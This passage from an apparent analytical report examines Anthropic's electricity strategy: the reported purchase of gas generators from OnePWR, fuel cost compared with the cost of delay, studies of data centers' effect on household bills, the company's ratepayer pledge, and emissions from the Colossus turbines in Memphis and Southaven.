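Anthropic also expects to need a great deal of electricity. In a statement about electricity prices, it wrote that training a single frontier model will soon require gigawatts of power, and that the US AI industry will need at least 50 GW of capacity over the next several years. It told investors that electricity demand had grown faster than generating capacity and transmission networks. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, forecasts that summer peak demand will rise by 224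 GW over the next ten years, according to RunReady (2026), a magazine published by a Caterpillar dealer. This increase is more than 69% larger than the one the corporation predicted in 2024.

A data center with its own power plant does not have to wait for the utility. It still needs machines, permits and a gas supply, but the developer can arrange these during construction. Gray Oak Power, a Houston company that develops such plants, says in a statement carried by Capital City Rock that on-site gas generation can start five or more years ahead of a utility's timetable. Gray Oak profits when customers believe this, so five years is probably optimistic.

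A data center can also run on generators first and switch to the grid later. Mining Connection describes how the developer Takanock supplies a data center from on-site generators until its substation is complete, then uses them as a resource for the wider grid. Similarly, if Anthropic got a grid connection in 2031, it would already have used the generators for several years and could keep them as a backup.

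Generators shorten the wait only if the buyer can get them quickly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*, Anthropic is taking over old orders, so it doesn't have to wait for Caterpillar to schedule a new one. Hong reports that the OnePWR machines should all arrive by about the end of 2028. A six-year wait starting in September 2026 would end in 2032.

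Six years is probably not the normal wait for every kind of generator. American Intelligence & Power Corporation, the developer of a data-center campus called Monarch, has ordered 2 GW of Caterpillar gas engines for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027, according to Heavy Equipment Guide. The company expects them to produce power within months of delivery. The largest turbines generally take longer to obtain than such engines, so the time Anthropic saved depends partly on which machines it bought.

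### The machines and their permits

Press accounts differ on what the machines are. The Tom's Hardware headline calls them turbines, while other reports describe them as large or heavy-duty generators. Caterpillar makes both gas turbines and reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders, as a car engine does, to turn a generator.

Caterpillar's large gas engines produce roughly 2.5 megawatts each, so 1.7 GW would take nearly 700 of them. A plant with so many small units loses little output when one fails, and its owner can start using the first machines before the last ones arrive. The trade magazine RER says the G3516, the model ordered for Monarch, suits data centers because it starts quickly, adjusts to changes in demand and can run continuously. Power Progress reports that a campus in Utah, planned for up to 4 GW, will use another Caterpillar engine, the G3520K, and capture its waste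 heat for cooling.

Engines and simple-cycle turbines burn more gas per kilowatt-hour than a modern combined-cycle plant, which uses its hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. But a combined-cycle plant is larger and takes longer to build. Better Data Center Project, a campaign group, estimates that 2.5 GW of Anthropic's contracted power will come from on-site gas, 80% of it from simple-cycle turbines and engines. The estimate appears to count generation at known sites. The location of the OnePWR machines is unknown, so they could add to the 2.5 GW or supply sites already included in it.

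The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic斥资34亿美元采购1.7GW燃气发电设备保障数据中心供电* (2026) reports that the equipment will arrive in stages, starting soon and continuing for up to two years. If it includes the 400 megawatts that OnePWR had in stock in February, Anthropic could begin installing part of it immediately. OnePWR's February figures add up to about 1.2 GW, roughly 500 megawatts less than Anthropic's 1.7 GW total, so OnePWR either ordered the rest later or expected it after its 24-month period.

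Anthropic, or whoever operates the machines for it, will need air permits for every site. The US Clean Air Act requires a large new source of pollution to have a permit before construction. Most engine and simple-cycle plants face the strictest federal review if they could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. Where the air already violates federal standards, the threshold is 100 tons or lower. A plant of several hundred megawatts can easily exceed these thresholds unless catalysts clean its exhaust. Because the strict review can take a year or more, developers often install enough pollution controls to qualify for a simpler permit.

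The site may also need zoning approval, a noise permit and a new pipeline connection. Many states restrict by law who may sell electricity to a customer, even from a plant next door. A company that owns the generators and uses the electricity itself often faces fewer restrictions. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that on-site arrangements are feasible only in some jurisdictions. It has announced data centers in Texas and New York, but no public report has linked the OnePWR machines to either state, so investors can't check whether any of the necessary permits exist.

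### Fuel prices compared with delay

Anthropic will have to buy gas for the generators every year, and it will lose sales if a data center is late. A rough calculation shows which matters more. It assumes that the generators run at 80% of capacity on average, which allows for maintenance and spare units, and use 8,500 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kilowatt-hour, a reasonable figure for large engines. The table uses a gas price of $4 per million Btu (MMBtu), the usual US pricing unit, as an illustration, not a forecast.

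| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the generators | $3.4 billion ÷ 1.7 million kilowatts | $2,000 per kilowatt |
| Electricity in a year | 1.7 GW × 8,760 hours × 80% | 11.9 TWh |
| Gas in a year | 11.9 billion kilowatt-hours × 8,500 Btu | 101 million MMBtu |
| Fuel bill at $4 per MMBtu | 101 million × $4 | About $405 million a year |
| Effect of a $1 rise in the gas price | 101 million × $1 | About $100 million a year |

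A $1 rise that lasted 20 years would therefore cost about $2 billion, more than half the price of the generators. The cost would be higher with less efficient machines. At 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible for simple-cycle turbines, each $1 rise would cost about $119 million a year.

If 1 GW of compute arrived six months late, Anthropic would lose an estimated $6.8 billion or so in sales. Rijo reports from the November 2 amendment that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is slightly more than Mowshowitz's earlier figure and equals $68 billion at an annual rate. Parekh put the company's 2026 capacity at 5 GW. That works out to $13.6 billion of revenue per gigawatt per year, or about $6.8 billion over six months.

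The true figure could be higher, because Anthropic probably had less than 5 GW running during the third quarter. Peterson (2026), an investment analyst, estimated its capacity at 2 GW at the start of the year. If it averaged 3.5 GW in the quarter, the same delay would cost $9.7 billion.

Each $1 per MMBtu increase in the gas price adds about $60 million a year to the fuel cost of 1 GW of generation. The price would have to rise by about $114 and stay there for a year for the added cost to match the $6.8 billion in lost sales. At $4 per MMBtu, fuel for 1 GW costs less than 2% of the revenue that gigawatt brings in. This is the main reason AI companies are willing to pay more for power that comes early.

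But the lost profit would probably be smaller than the lost revenue. During a delay, Anthropic might not have to pay for the chips, and it would burn no gas. It could also rent short-term compute, as it did in the third quarter, and keep some of the sales at a higher cost. Some of its compute trains future models and brings in no revenue until later. If these factors reduce the loss to a fifth of the missing revenue, or about $1.4 billion, a $1 rise in the gas price would take about 23 years to cost as much, and a $4 rise would take less than six. So delay is the larger risk in any one year, but a lasting rise in the gas price could cost more over a 20-year contract.

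### Who pays for the gas, and how it arrives

Anthropic also has to pay for the fuel at some planned sites, under terms that the filing does not connect to OnePWR, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026). These fuel costs add to the gas-price exposure from the OnePWR machines.

Such terms are common in the power industry. A plant's owner borrows against a steady payment for making the plant available, and its lenders do not want a jump in gas prices to use up that payment, so the customer pays for the fuel separately. Anthropic could limit its exposure to gas prices by agreeing on a fixed price in advance or by buying futures, but few sellers will fix a price for 20 years.

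If Anthropic owns the OnePWR generators outright, it will probably still have to buy their gas, but it would have more freedom over when to run them. Once a site had a grid connection, Anthropic could turn them off whenever grid electricity was cheaper. Under a take-or-pay contract with another plant owner, it might save the fuel costs but would still owe the fixed payment.

The filing's warnings about gas appear under the heading "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints", according to Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026). The article interprets the passage as showing that Anthropic worries less about gas supply than about getting enough pipeline capacity to deliver it. The trade publication covers gas drilling in Appalachia and its readers would profit from new pipelines, but its interpretation is sensible. At 80% use, the OnePWR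 generators would burn about 0.27 billion cubic feet of gas a day, roughly 0.3% of US consumption. The country can easily supply that much, but a single pipeline that is already nearly full may not be able to deliver it.

Pipelines mainly sell firm service, which reserves space in advance, and interruptible service, which uses whatever space is left. In a cold spell, the utilities that heat homes use their reserved space, so a power plant with interruptible service can lose its supply. During the February 2021 freeze in Texas, gas prices exceeded $100 per MMBtu at several local trading points. At $100, the fuel to run all 1.7 GW at full output would cost about $35 million a day.

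Anthropic has to compete with other data centers and gas exporters for firm service. Latitude Media reported in October that foreign demand for US gas was already high because of the war with Iran and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Clean energy is an alternative, but the company told investors that it might not get enough in time or might have to pay more for it.

### Whether the purchase lowers the risk

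The case that Anthropic has reduced its power risk is strongest for the equipment risk described in the filing. When it published that warning, Anthropic had apparently already secured 1.7 GW of generators from two-year-old orders, about 11% of the 15 GW it plans to have by 2028. Even if gas prices rise, getting a large site running months earlier could be worth billions of dollars in sales. The generators also have resale value while the shortage lasts, as OnePWR has just shown. If a county refused to let Anthropic install them, the company could move them or sell them to another developer.

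But some of the risks Anthropic has taken on can also cause delays. Generators waiting for an air permit or a pipeline produce no electricity, and Anthropic can't pay to skip the permit process as it did to skip Caterpillar's waiting list. A late pipeline could cost it the same $6.8 billion per gigawatt as a late transmission line. Whether the deal shortens the wait therefore depends on the sites, which remain unknown.

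Running the plants will be difficult too. Latitude Media describes data-center developers who called for help with damaged turbines because they lacked maintenance expertise. When thousands of chips start or stop a task together, the site's demand can change by megawatts within milliseconds, which strains the generators. Turbines have cracked at small projects in Britain and at the Memphis site whose computing capacity Anthropic rents. At a data center in Loudoun County, Virginia, a failure at the on-site gas plant forced the operator to run diesel generators for nearly 24 hours, and residents complained about noise and air pollution.

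Developers can add batteries to absorb the sudden changes, as at Monarch, but press accounts of the OnePWR deal do not mention any. Jon Parella, who runs a battery company, told Latitude Media that data-center sites also need "mechanics who know how to fix and maintain gas engines". OnePWR's chief executive, David Coker, made a similar argument in February, saying that equipment would not solve the power problem without a team to carry out the work. Anthropic acquired the means to install the generators but not OnePWR's employees, so it will have to hire staff or contractors to run them.

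Owning the generators would also tie Anthropic more closely to their noise and exhaust. At a cloud provider's campus, Anthropic can say that someone else chose the power source, but that would be harder to say about machines it had bought for $3.4 billion. Stan's article on the purchase ends by mentioning a lawsuit over the gas turbines in Memphis, and others are likely to make the same comparison. Even if every generator had its permit, the carbon emissions would add to the brand scrutiny that Anthropic described in the filing.

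The purchase therefore makes good financial sense if Anthropic has sites with permits and firm gas service ready for the generators. If it doesn't, it will have the generators but still have to wait for approvals. Investors can't tell from the filing whether Anthropic has such sites.

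## Household electricity bills and Anthropic's pledge to cover increases

Even with its own generators, Anthropic will need utilities to connect many of its data centers, and state regulators will have to approve some of the contracts. It warned in its filing that these connections and approvals could become harder to get if people think its search for power is raising their utility costs. Anthropic had tried to address this concern months earlier by promising to cover the price increases its data centers cause for consumers, including by paying for the grid upgrades they need (SiliconANGLE, February 11, 2026).

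Keeping that promise requires working out how large the increases are. Economists who have studied the question disagree about whether data centers have raised household bills or lowered them.

### How a data center changes other people's bills

State regulators let a utility recover its approved costs, plus a return on its investments, through the regulated prices that households and businesses pay. When a utility builds a transmission line or substation for a data center, it often spreads part of the cost across these customers. The grid operator PJM serves all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. Customers in seven of those states are paying for $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades made for data centers between 2022 and 2024, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy at the University of Pennsylvania.

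A data center can also raise the price of the electricity itself. In a wholesale market, where power plants sell to utilities, the most expensive plant needed in a given hour generally sets the price that all of them receive. If a data center's demand brings a more expensive plant into use, every buyer in that market pays more for that hour. The effect is larger when fewer cheap plants are idle.

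Some regions also hold capacity auctions, which pay plant owners to be available on the days of highest demand. In PJM, the auction price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $270 for the next. The consultancy E3 attributes about half of the increase to growth in demand, and the rest to rule changes, plant retirements and other limits on supply. IPPSR, a policy institute at Michigan State University, noted in December 2025 that utilities with their own plants are less exposed to these prices, because they can supply their own capacity instead of buying it from PJM.

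Ratepayers can also face higher bills if the expected demand never comes. A utility that builds a gas plant for a new data-center campus expects to recover the cost over decades. If the campus closes early or never opens, the utility's remaining customers must pay whatever cost is left.

But a data center can lower other customers' bills. Lines and power plants cost nearly the same to own no matter how much electricity a utility sells, and a data center buys a lot of it at all hours. If the network has spare capacity, the data center's payments cover some of the fixed costs that other customers would otherwise bear.

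A hypothetical utility has fixed costs of $200 million a year and sells 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so it has to collect 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them before paying for fuel. A data center then asks to connect and buy another 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The table assumes all customers pay the same rate.

| Case | Fixed costs to share | Sales (kilowatt-hours) | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
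|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $200 million | 2 billion | 10 cents |
| Upgrades cost $40 million a year | $240 million | 3 billion | 8 cents |
| Upgrades cost $160 million a year | $360 million | 3 billion | 12 cents |
| Upgrades cost $40 million a year, but the data center never opens | $240 million | 2 billion | 12 cents |
| Upgrades cost $160 million a year, and the data center pays for them separately | $200 million | 3 billion | 6.7 cents |

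At the old rate, the data center would contribute $100 million a year, so other customers gain if its upgrades cost less than that and lose if they cost more. For a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, a change of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour changes the monthly bill by $18.

Customers receive the saving only if regulators pass it on. Burgess (2026) argues in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* that some utilities are trying to combine updated costs with older, lower sales figures when they apply for new rates. A utility that succeeded would collect more than its costs, and the new sales would benefit its owners instead of its customers.

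### Evidence on household bills

*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), links data-center arrivals between 2010 and 2024 to US electric utilities' prices and investments. It estimates that a data center's arrival raises residential rates by 2.1% and average rates for all customers by 2.7%. The average US residential price in July 2026 was 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At that price, 2.1% is about $3.40 a month for a household using 900 kilowatt-hours.

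The effect depends heavily on who owns the utility. Average rates rose 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, rose less at publicly owned ones, and showed no increase at customer-owned cooperatives. One likely reason is that investor-owned utilities earn a return on what they build. Meeks and colleagues found that data centers led utilities to invest more, and that regulators increased the value of the assets on which utilities may earn that return. Prices rose less where utilities made fuller use of existing equipment, as in the table's cheaper case.

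By contrast, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers lowered residential rates between 2015 and 2024. The researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities largely fund. Simply comparing states could mislead, because developers may choose places where power is already cheap. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Many data centers stand near those routes, and the plan should have little other effect on today's electricity prices except through population and economic activity, for which the researchers adjusted separately.

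The study found that a 10% increase in a state's data-center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by about 0.4%. From 2019 to 2024, the average customer lived in a state where capacity grew by 160%, which the study estimates cut rates by 6%. A short EPRI (2026) brief on the same work reports that doubling capacity lowers prices by 3.5%. That would compound to a fall of about 5% for 160% growth, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

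Latitude Media points out that the EPRI data end before 2025 and so cover a period when the grid still had spare capacity and cheap gas held down generating costs. Watten and colleagues themselves caution that supply constraints could reverse the effect. Timing can't explain the whole disagreement, though, since the MIT data also end in 2024. The unit of analysis may explain more of it, because MIT followed individual utilities while EPRI used states, and an increase at one utility can disappear in a state average.

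Studies with later data mostly find increases, some of them small. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Harvard and University of Pennsylvania working paper on data centers added between 2020 and 2025. The working paper associates those data centers with a rise of $1.70 per megawatt-hour for households at the utilities studied, or about $1.50 a month, and $5.40 per megawatt-hour for industry. *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey’s Electric Bills?* (Tuvel, 2026) answers "mostly not yet."

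Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimate that data centers paid 38% of the $8.25 billion in new grid infrastructure costs linked to their growth on four major grids in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). The other $5.13 billion fell largely on residents. That would be about $3 a month if spread over every US household, but customers outside the four grids did not share it. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers* (2026) reports that lower-income, rural households bore a disproportionate share.

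The consultancy E3 disputes that households have subsidized data centers in the past. Its *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and Patel, 2026) reviewed the quantitative research and found no evidence of such a subsidy. E3 had reached the same conclusion about Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, in an earlier study for the state legislature's audit commission. But the commission estimated in 2024 that a typical customer of Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, could pay $14 to $37 a month more by 2040, before inflation.

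Wholesale prices have risen more than household rates. *Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), models 23 regional markets hour by hour. It estimates that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally and 15% in northern Virginia by 2025, and that the national effect will reach 12.3% by 2028. Wholesale power makes up only part of a household bill, and many utilities buy it under contracts lasting several years, so household bills rise more slowly and by a smaller percentage.

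Anthropic has announced data centers in Texas. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modeled 371 projects announced there, totaling 38.9 GW by 2030. In one representative case, serving them all raised residential costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or almost $15 a month for the household in the earlier example. Higher wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for 32%. Developers will probably not finish all 371 projects, so the real increase should be smaller.

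### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic first promises to pay for 100% of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including the share that utilities would otherwise pass on to consumers. It will pay through higher monthly electricity charges. This commitment is the clearest part of the pledge, and in the worked example it would cut the rate from 12 cents to 6.7 cents.

Because Anthropic would pay monthly, other customers would still depend on it staying. If it left after ten years and a line took 40 years to pay off, they would owe the remaining cost unless the contract included an exit fee. The pledge's wording could also lead to disputes over larger regional lines. A utility can identify a substation it built for one campus, but a long transmission line may serve ten campuses and a growing city.

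Anthropic is less definite about the price of electricity itself. It says it will "work to bring net-new power generation online" to match its data centers' needs, but not whether the new plants must run at the same hours as the data centers or be in the same region. A solar farm could generate as much electricity as a data center uses in a year and still leave the data center buying from the market every night.

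Economic modeling supports the emphasis on new plants. Crampes and Estache (2026), in *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks*, show in a theoretical model that existing users generally lose in the short run. They recover their losses later only if the newcomer finances its own capacity and data centers do not have too much bargaining power. In the Texas model, allowing new gas plants near the data centers cut the residential increase from 1.64 to 0.92 cents, which left more than half of the increase in place.

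Until enough new generation is running, Anthropic will work with utilities and "external experts" to "estimate and cover demand-driven price effects". It gives no formula, and research shows that the amount depends heavily on the method used. Experts using EPRI's method could conclude that Anthropic owes nothing, while those using the Dallas Fed's model would conclude that it owes a sizable amount. The experts would also have to decide whom to pay, because Kay and colleagues found that trade between regions spreads the increases to places with few data centers. A household could be paying more because of a data center two states away.

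Anthropic also says it is investing in systems that reduce its data centers' power use when demand peaks. This could hold down wholesale prices and reduce the need for new power plants, although EPRI (2026) said in January that flexible data centers still needed testing. The last part of the pledge, which covers jobs, water-efficient cooling and local partnerships, has little to do with bills.

The commitments vary by site. Anthropic makes them "directly" where it works with partners to develop data centers for its own workloads, as at the Anthropic Direct sites. Where it leases capacity from existing data centers, it is only "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices. This weaker commitment appears to cover the Memphis capacity rented from SpaceX. A campus that a cloud company builds mainly for Anthropic could fall under either commitment, depending on whether Anthropic counts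 as having helped develop it.

Nobody outside Anthropic has a stated duty to check whether it keeps the pledge. The company says it will share updates, and external experts would help estimate the price effects, but Anthropic does not name the experts, promise to publish their work or set a deadline. State regulators would see the grid payments wherever they review Anthropic's electricity contracts, so that part of the pledge is the easiest for outsiders to verify. The price effects, which account for two-thirds of the increase in the Texas model, would be harder to verify.

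### The White House pledge and the record so far

On March 4, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, President Trump hosted technology executives at the White House for the signing of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Grist's *Data centers are straining the grid* (2026) reports that the executives promised to pay a fair share of their data centers' energy costs. At the event, Trump said of data centers, "They need some PR help." Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, however, told Fox News that data centers had not raised anyone's bill, according to E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices*.

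By October more than 300 organizations had joined the White House pledge, EconoTimes reported, citing White House figures. Signatories supply about 80% of the electricity that US homes and businesses use, so many of them must be utilities. EconoTimes describes Anthropic's promise separately and does not say the company signed. Even if Anthropic did sign, the White House pledge would add little to what it had already offered.

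There is little evidence yet that Anthropic's pledge has changed anyone's bill. EconoTimes noted that the AI companies' announcements describe intended protections without giving household bills before and after. In November it added that Anthropic's amended filing contained no estimate of how the reported generator purchase would affect households. The generators could count as new power under the pledge and would reduce the company's demand on the grid. But they would also burn gas that other power plants need, which could raise gas prices and therefore the cost of electricity for everyone.

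The pledge is also less than a year old, and most of the data centers it covers have not opened. Utilities usually recover the cost of a power line after finishing it, so large payments would not be due yet. The pledge will be easier to judge once the first large Anthropic Direct sites connect to the grid and regulators publish the terms.

### Rules that could make the payments compulsory

Several states already require large users to pay some of the costs that Anthropic has volunteered to cover. They do so through large-load tariffs, which set special rates and contract terms for customers above a certain size. In July 2025 Ohio regulators approved a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio that requires new data centers above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85% of the power they have reserved, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Indiana had approved similar terms for Indiana Michigan Power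 in February 2025, with a minimum of 80%. Virginia followed in November 2025 with 14-year contracts for Dominion's largest customers.

Minimum payments protect other customers when expected demand doesn't materialize. They work less well against rising wholesale prices, since a data center can pay its full share of every line and still push up the price of power for its neighbors. E3 (2026) concludes that under the right system conditions and rate structures, data centers can ease the upward pressure on rates. System conditions matter because no tariff can make up for a shortage of power plants.

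The Texas grid operator divides transmission costs according to how much power large users draw during the four summer hours when monthly demand peaks. A data center that switches off in those hours can avoid most of its share, leaving households to pay more. Anthropic's curtailment systems could therefore lower wholesale prices in Texas while shifting transmission costs onto the customers it has promised to protect, unless it pays those costs anyway. Zhou and colleagues found that leaving data centers out of the cost-sharing base would raise the residential increase from 1.64 to 1.87 cents. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, required regulators to review how they divide the costs.

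The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity markets and interstate transmission, while states oversee sales to final customers. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider taking charge of how users above 20 megawatts connect to the transmission system. Under his proposal, these users would pay the full cost of the network upgrades assigned to them, much as Anthropic has promised to do. Those that agreed to reduce their use on request, or brought their own generation, could connect faster. Wright asked for final action by April 30, 2026. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (2026), a review published that June with support from Google's charitable arm, still discussed federal measures as proposals.

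In December 2025, FERC had already ordered PJM to write clearer rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant, including what they must pay for using the grid. PJM submitted its terms in early 2026. Neither measure would solve the problem in Texas, because most of the state's grid lies outside FERC's authority over transmission and wholesale rates.

Anthropic would benefit from compulsory rules because its competitors would have to bear the same costs and residents would find a regulator's order more convincing than a company's promise. But Anthropic could no longer decide for itself how much it owes, and minimum payments would add to its existing take-or-pay obligations.

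### What the pledge could cost

Anthropic set no limit on its payments, but their possible range can be roughly estimated. Texas households use about 170 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so an increase of 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost them $2.8 billion a year, or about $72 million for each gigawatt of data centers in the model. If "consumers" in the pledge includes businesses, the figure might triple to more than $200 million. Anthropic's revenue works out to about $13.6 billion a year per gigawatt, so it could afford either amount.

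PJM's capacity auction gives a much higher figure. The total cost of capacity rose by about $12.5 billion between the two auctions, while forecast peak demand rose by only about 3.2 GW. E3 estimates that growth in demand caused half of the increase in price. If it also caused half of the increase in total cost, each new gigawatt cost customers about $1.9 billion a year, which is 26 times the Texas household figure and about 14% of Anthropic's revenue per gigawatt. This is an upper estimate, because utilities with their own plants did not bear the full cost and new plants should eventually bring the price down.

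Whether the pledge is a good bargain depends on which annual cost is closer to the truth, $72 million or $1.9 billion. A six-month delay at a 1 GW site might cost Anthropic about $1.4 billion after savings, on the cautious assumption used for the generators. If paying households avoided that delay, the payments would take 19 years to reach $1.4 billion at the lower figure but less than nine months at the higher one.

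The pledge probably lowers regulatory risk at individual sites, especially where Anthropic writes its grid payments into a contract that a state commission can enforce. A commission has less reason to refuse a customer that pays for its own substation. The pledge does less to address the public perception described in the filing. Average residential electricity prices rose 4.9% in the year to July 2026, for many reasons besides data centers, and families whose bills went up will not see any further increase that Anthropic prevented.

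## The Memphis data center that Anthropic rents from SpaceX

Anthropic's promise on electricity prices is weakest where the company leases capacity in existing data centers. The most controversial example is Colossus, a pair of data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's company xAI built them to train and run its chatbot Grok, and SpaceX has owned them since it acquired xAI in early 2026. Much of their electricity has come from gas turbines that xAI ran without air permits near largely Black neighborhoods.

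Anthropic does not own the turbines and is not a defendant in the lawsuits over them. But two of the filing's warnings apply to the site, one about scrutiny of Anthropic's brand and the other about its supply of compute.

### The contract

SpaceX disclosed the terms in May 2026, in the prospectus for its own share sale. According to the passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months while capacity ramped up. Either party can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its headline. Forlini's later figure of up to $120.5 billion for all of Anthropic's deals with SpaceX suggests the two companies have since agreed on much more capacity.

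The May agreements cover capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II", so Anthropic uses both data centers. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, which holds more than 220,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* puts Anthropic's total at about 325,000 GPUs, which leaves roughly 105,000 at Colossus 2, probably less than a quarter of the chips there.

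A GPU of this kind uses very roughly 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. At that rate, Anthropic's share would draw about 455 to 650 megawatts, or around a tenth of the 5 gigawatts that Parekh gives as Anthropic's capacity for 2026.

The annual fee of $15 billion is high for that much capacity. At Anthropic's average revenue of $13.6 billion per gigawatt, the chips would bring in $6 billion to $9 billion a year. Anthropic is probably paying extra for chips it could use immediately. If it counts a contract with a 90-day exit as short-term, the fee of $3.75 billion a quarter would make up three-quarters of the $5.0 billion in short-term compute costs that contributed to its third-quarter loss.

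Because of the notice period, Anthropic is firmly committed to only about three months of payments at any time. If the site becomes too expensive or embarrassing, Anthropic can get out of the contract much more easily than it could get out of a 20-year power agreement. But SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, can end the contract just as quickly.

### How xAI powered the data centers

Musk has said that xAI was told a new data center could take up to two years to build, so it looked for an empty factory and found a former Electrolux plant in South Memphis. By 2024 xAI was relying on temporary gas turbines there. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to county officials, an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which opposes the project, flew over the site and found 35 turbines.

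On July 2, 2025, after the SELC threatened to sue, the Shelby County Health Department issued a permit for 15 turbines. *Primary documents*, an online collection of records about the site, lists their potential nitrogen oxide emissions as 87.14 tons a year. According to an SELC attorney quoted in Scientific American, the temporary turbines disappeared from Memphis around the time similar ones began to appear across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

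The Southaven plant supplies Colossus 2. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI in July 2025 that its turbines would not need permits. The department considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The Clean Air Act requires these permits for stationary sources, such as power plants, and regulates vehicles and other mobile sources separately. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that temporary turbines still need permits if their emissions exceed the thresholds, although it is now considering more flexible rules for portable units.

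xAI kept adding turbines. It said in January that it was running 27, but Mississippi regulators counted 46 at the site in May, 60 in June and 69 by July, with a total capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. Ben King of the research firm Rhodium Group said that this much behind-the-meter generation at one site appeared to be "unprecedented", according to Pakistan Today's *xAI turbines near Black communities face permit scrutiny* (2026).

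In March 2026 Mississippi also permitted a permanent 41-turbine plant at the site with a capacity of around 1,200 megawatts. More than 300 people had attended the public hearing, and every speaker opposed the plant. At least 27 of the permanent turbines were under construction by July. On July 30, as the first temporary units approached their 12-month limit, the state signed an agreement with xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech that let 13 of them run until the end of the year and set a timetable for retiring the rest. The newest temporary units can stay until July 2027.

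### What the turbines emit

Burning gas at high temperature produces nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and can worsen asthma. In sunlight they react with other pollutants to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog, often downwind. ProPublica, citing the World Health Organization, notes that even brief exposure to smog raises the risk of respiratory problems, asthma and heart disease. Fine particles, also called soot or PM2.5, are small enough to reach deep into the lungs and enter the blood, and long-term exposure contributes to heart and lung disease. Turbines also release formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, and carbon monoxide, which reduces the blood's ability to carry oxygen.

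The table compares estimates of what the turbines could emit in a year. The NAACP, a civil-rights organization, is suing xAI and is represented by the SELC and Earthjustice, an environmental law group. The NAACP's figures come from Scientific American and Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

| Estimate | Turbines | Nitrogen oxides (tons) | Carbon monoxide (tons) | Formaldehyde (tons) |
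|---|---|---|---|---|
| County permit, Colossus 1, July 2025 | 15 | 87 | Not given | Not given |
| NAACP lawsuit, Southaven, April 2026 | 27 | More than 1,700 | 500 | 19 |
| NAACP motion, Southaven, May 2026 | 33 | 2,508 | Not given | Not given |
| Reuters analysis, Southaven, July 2026 | 30 | Nearly 2,500 | 4,000 | 22 |

The NAACP also estimated up to 180 tons of fine particles. It now alleges more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

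All of these figures are potential emissions, and the large gap between the carbon monoxide estimates shows how much they depend on the turbine models and operating assumptions. The nitrogen oxide estimates for Southaven are broadly consistent, at 63 to 83 tons per turbine, compared with about 6 tons for each permitted turbine in Memphis. Pollution controls probably explain most of the difference between the sites, which suggests how much a permit can reduce emissions.

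### Evidence on exposure

The most detailed public account of who lives near the plant is Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026), published on July 14. Reuters obtained emails between Mississippi regulators and xAI's consultants through a public-records request. The emails listed 59 turbines without federal permits, at least 57 of them in Mississippi, and included manufacturers' emissions data for 32. Reuters calculated the emissions of the 30 at Southaven by assuming they ran continuously at 80% of capacity.

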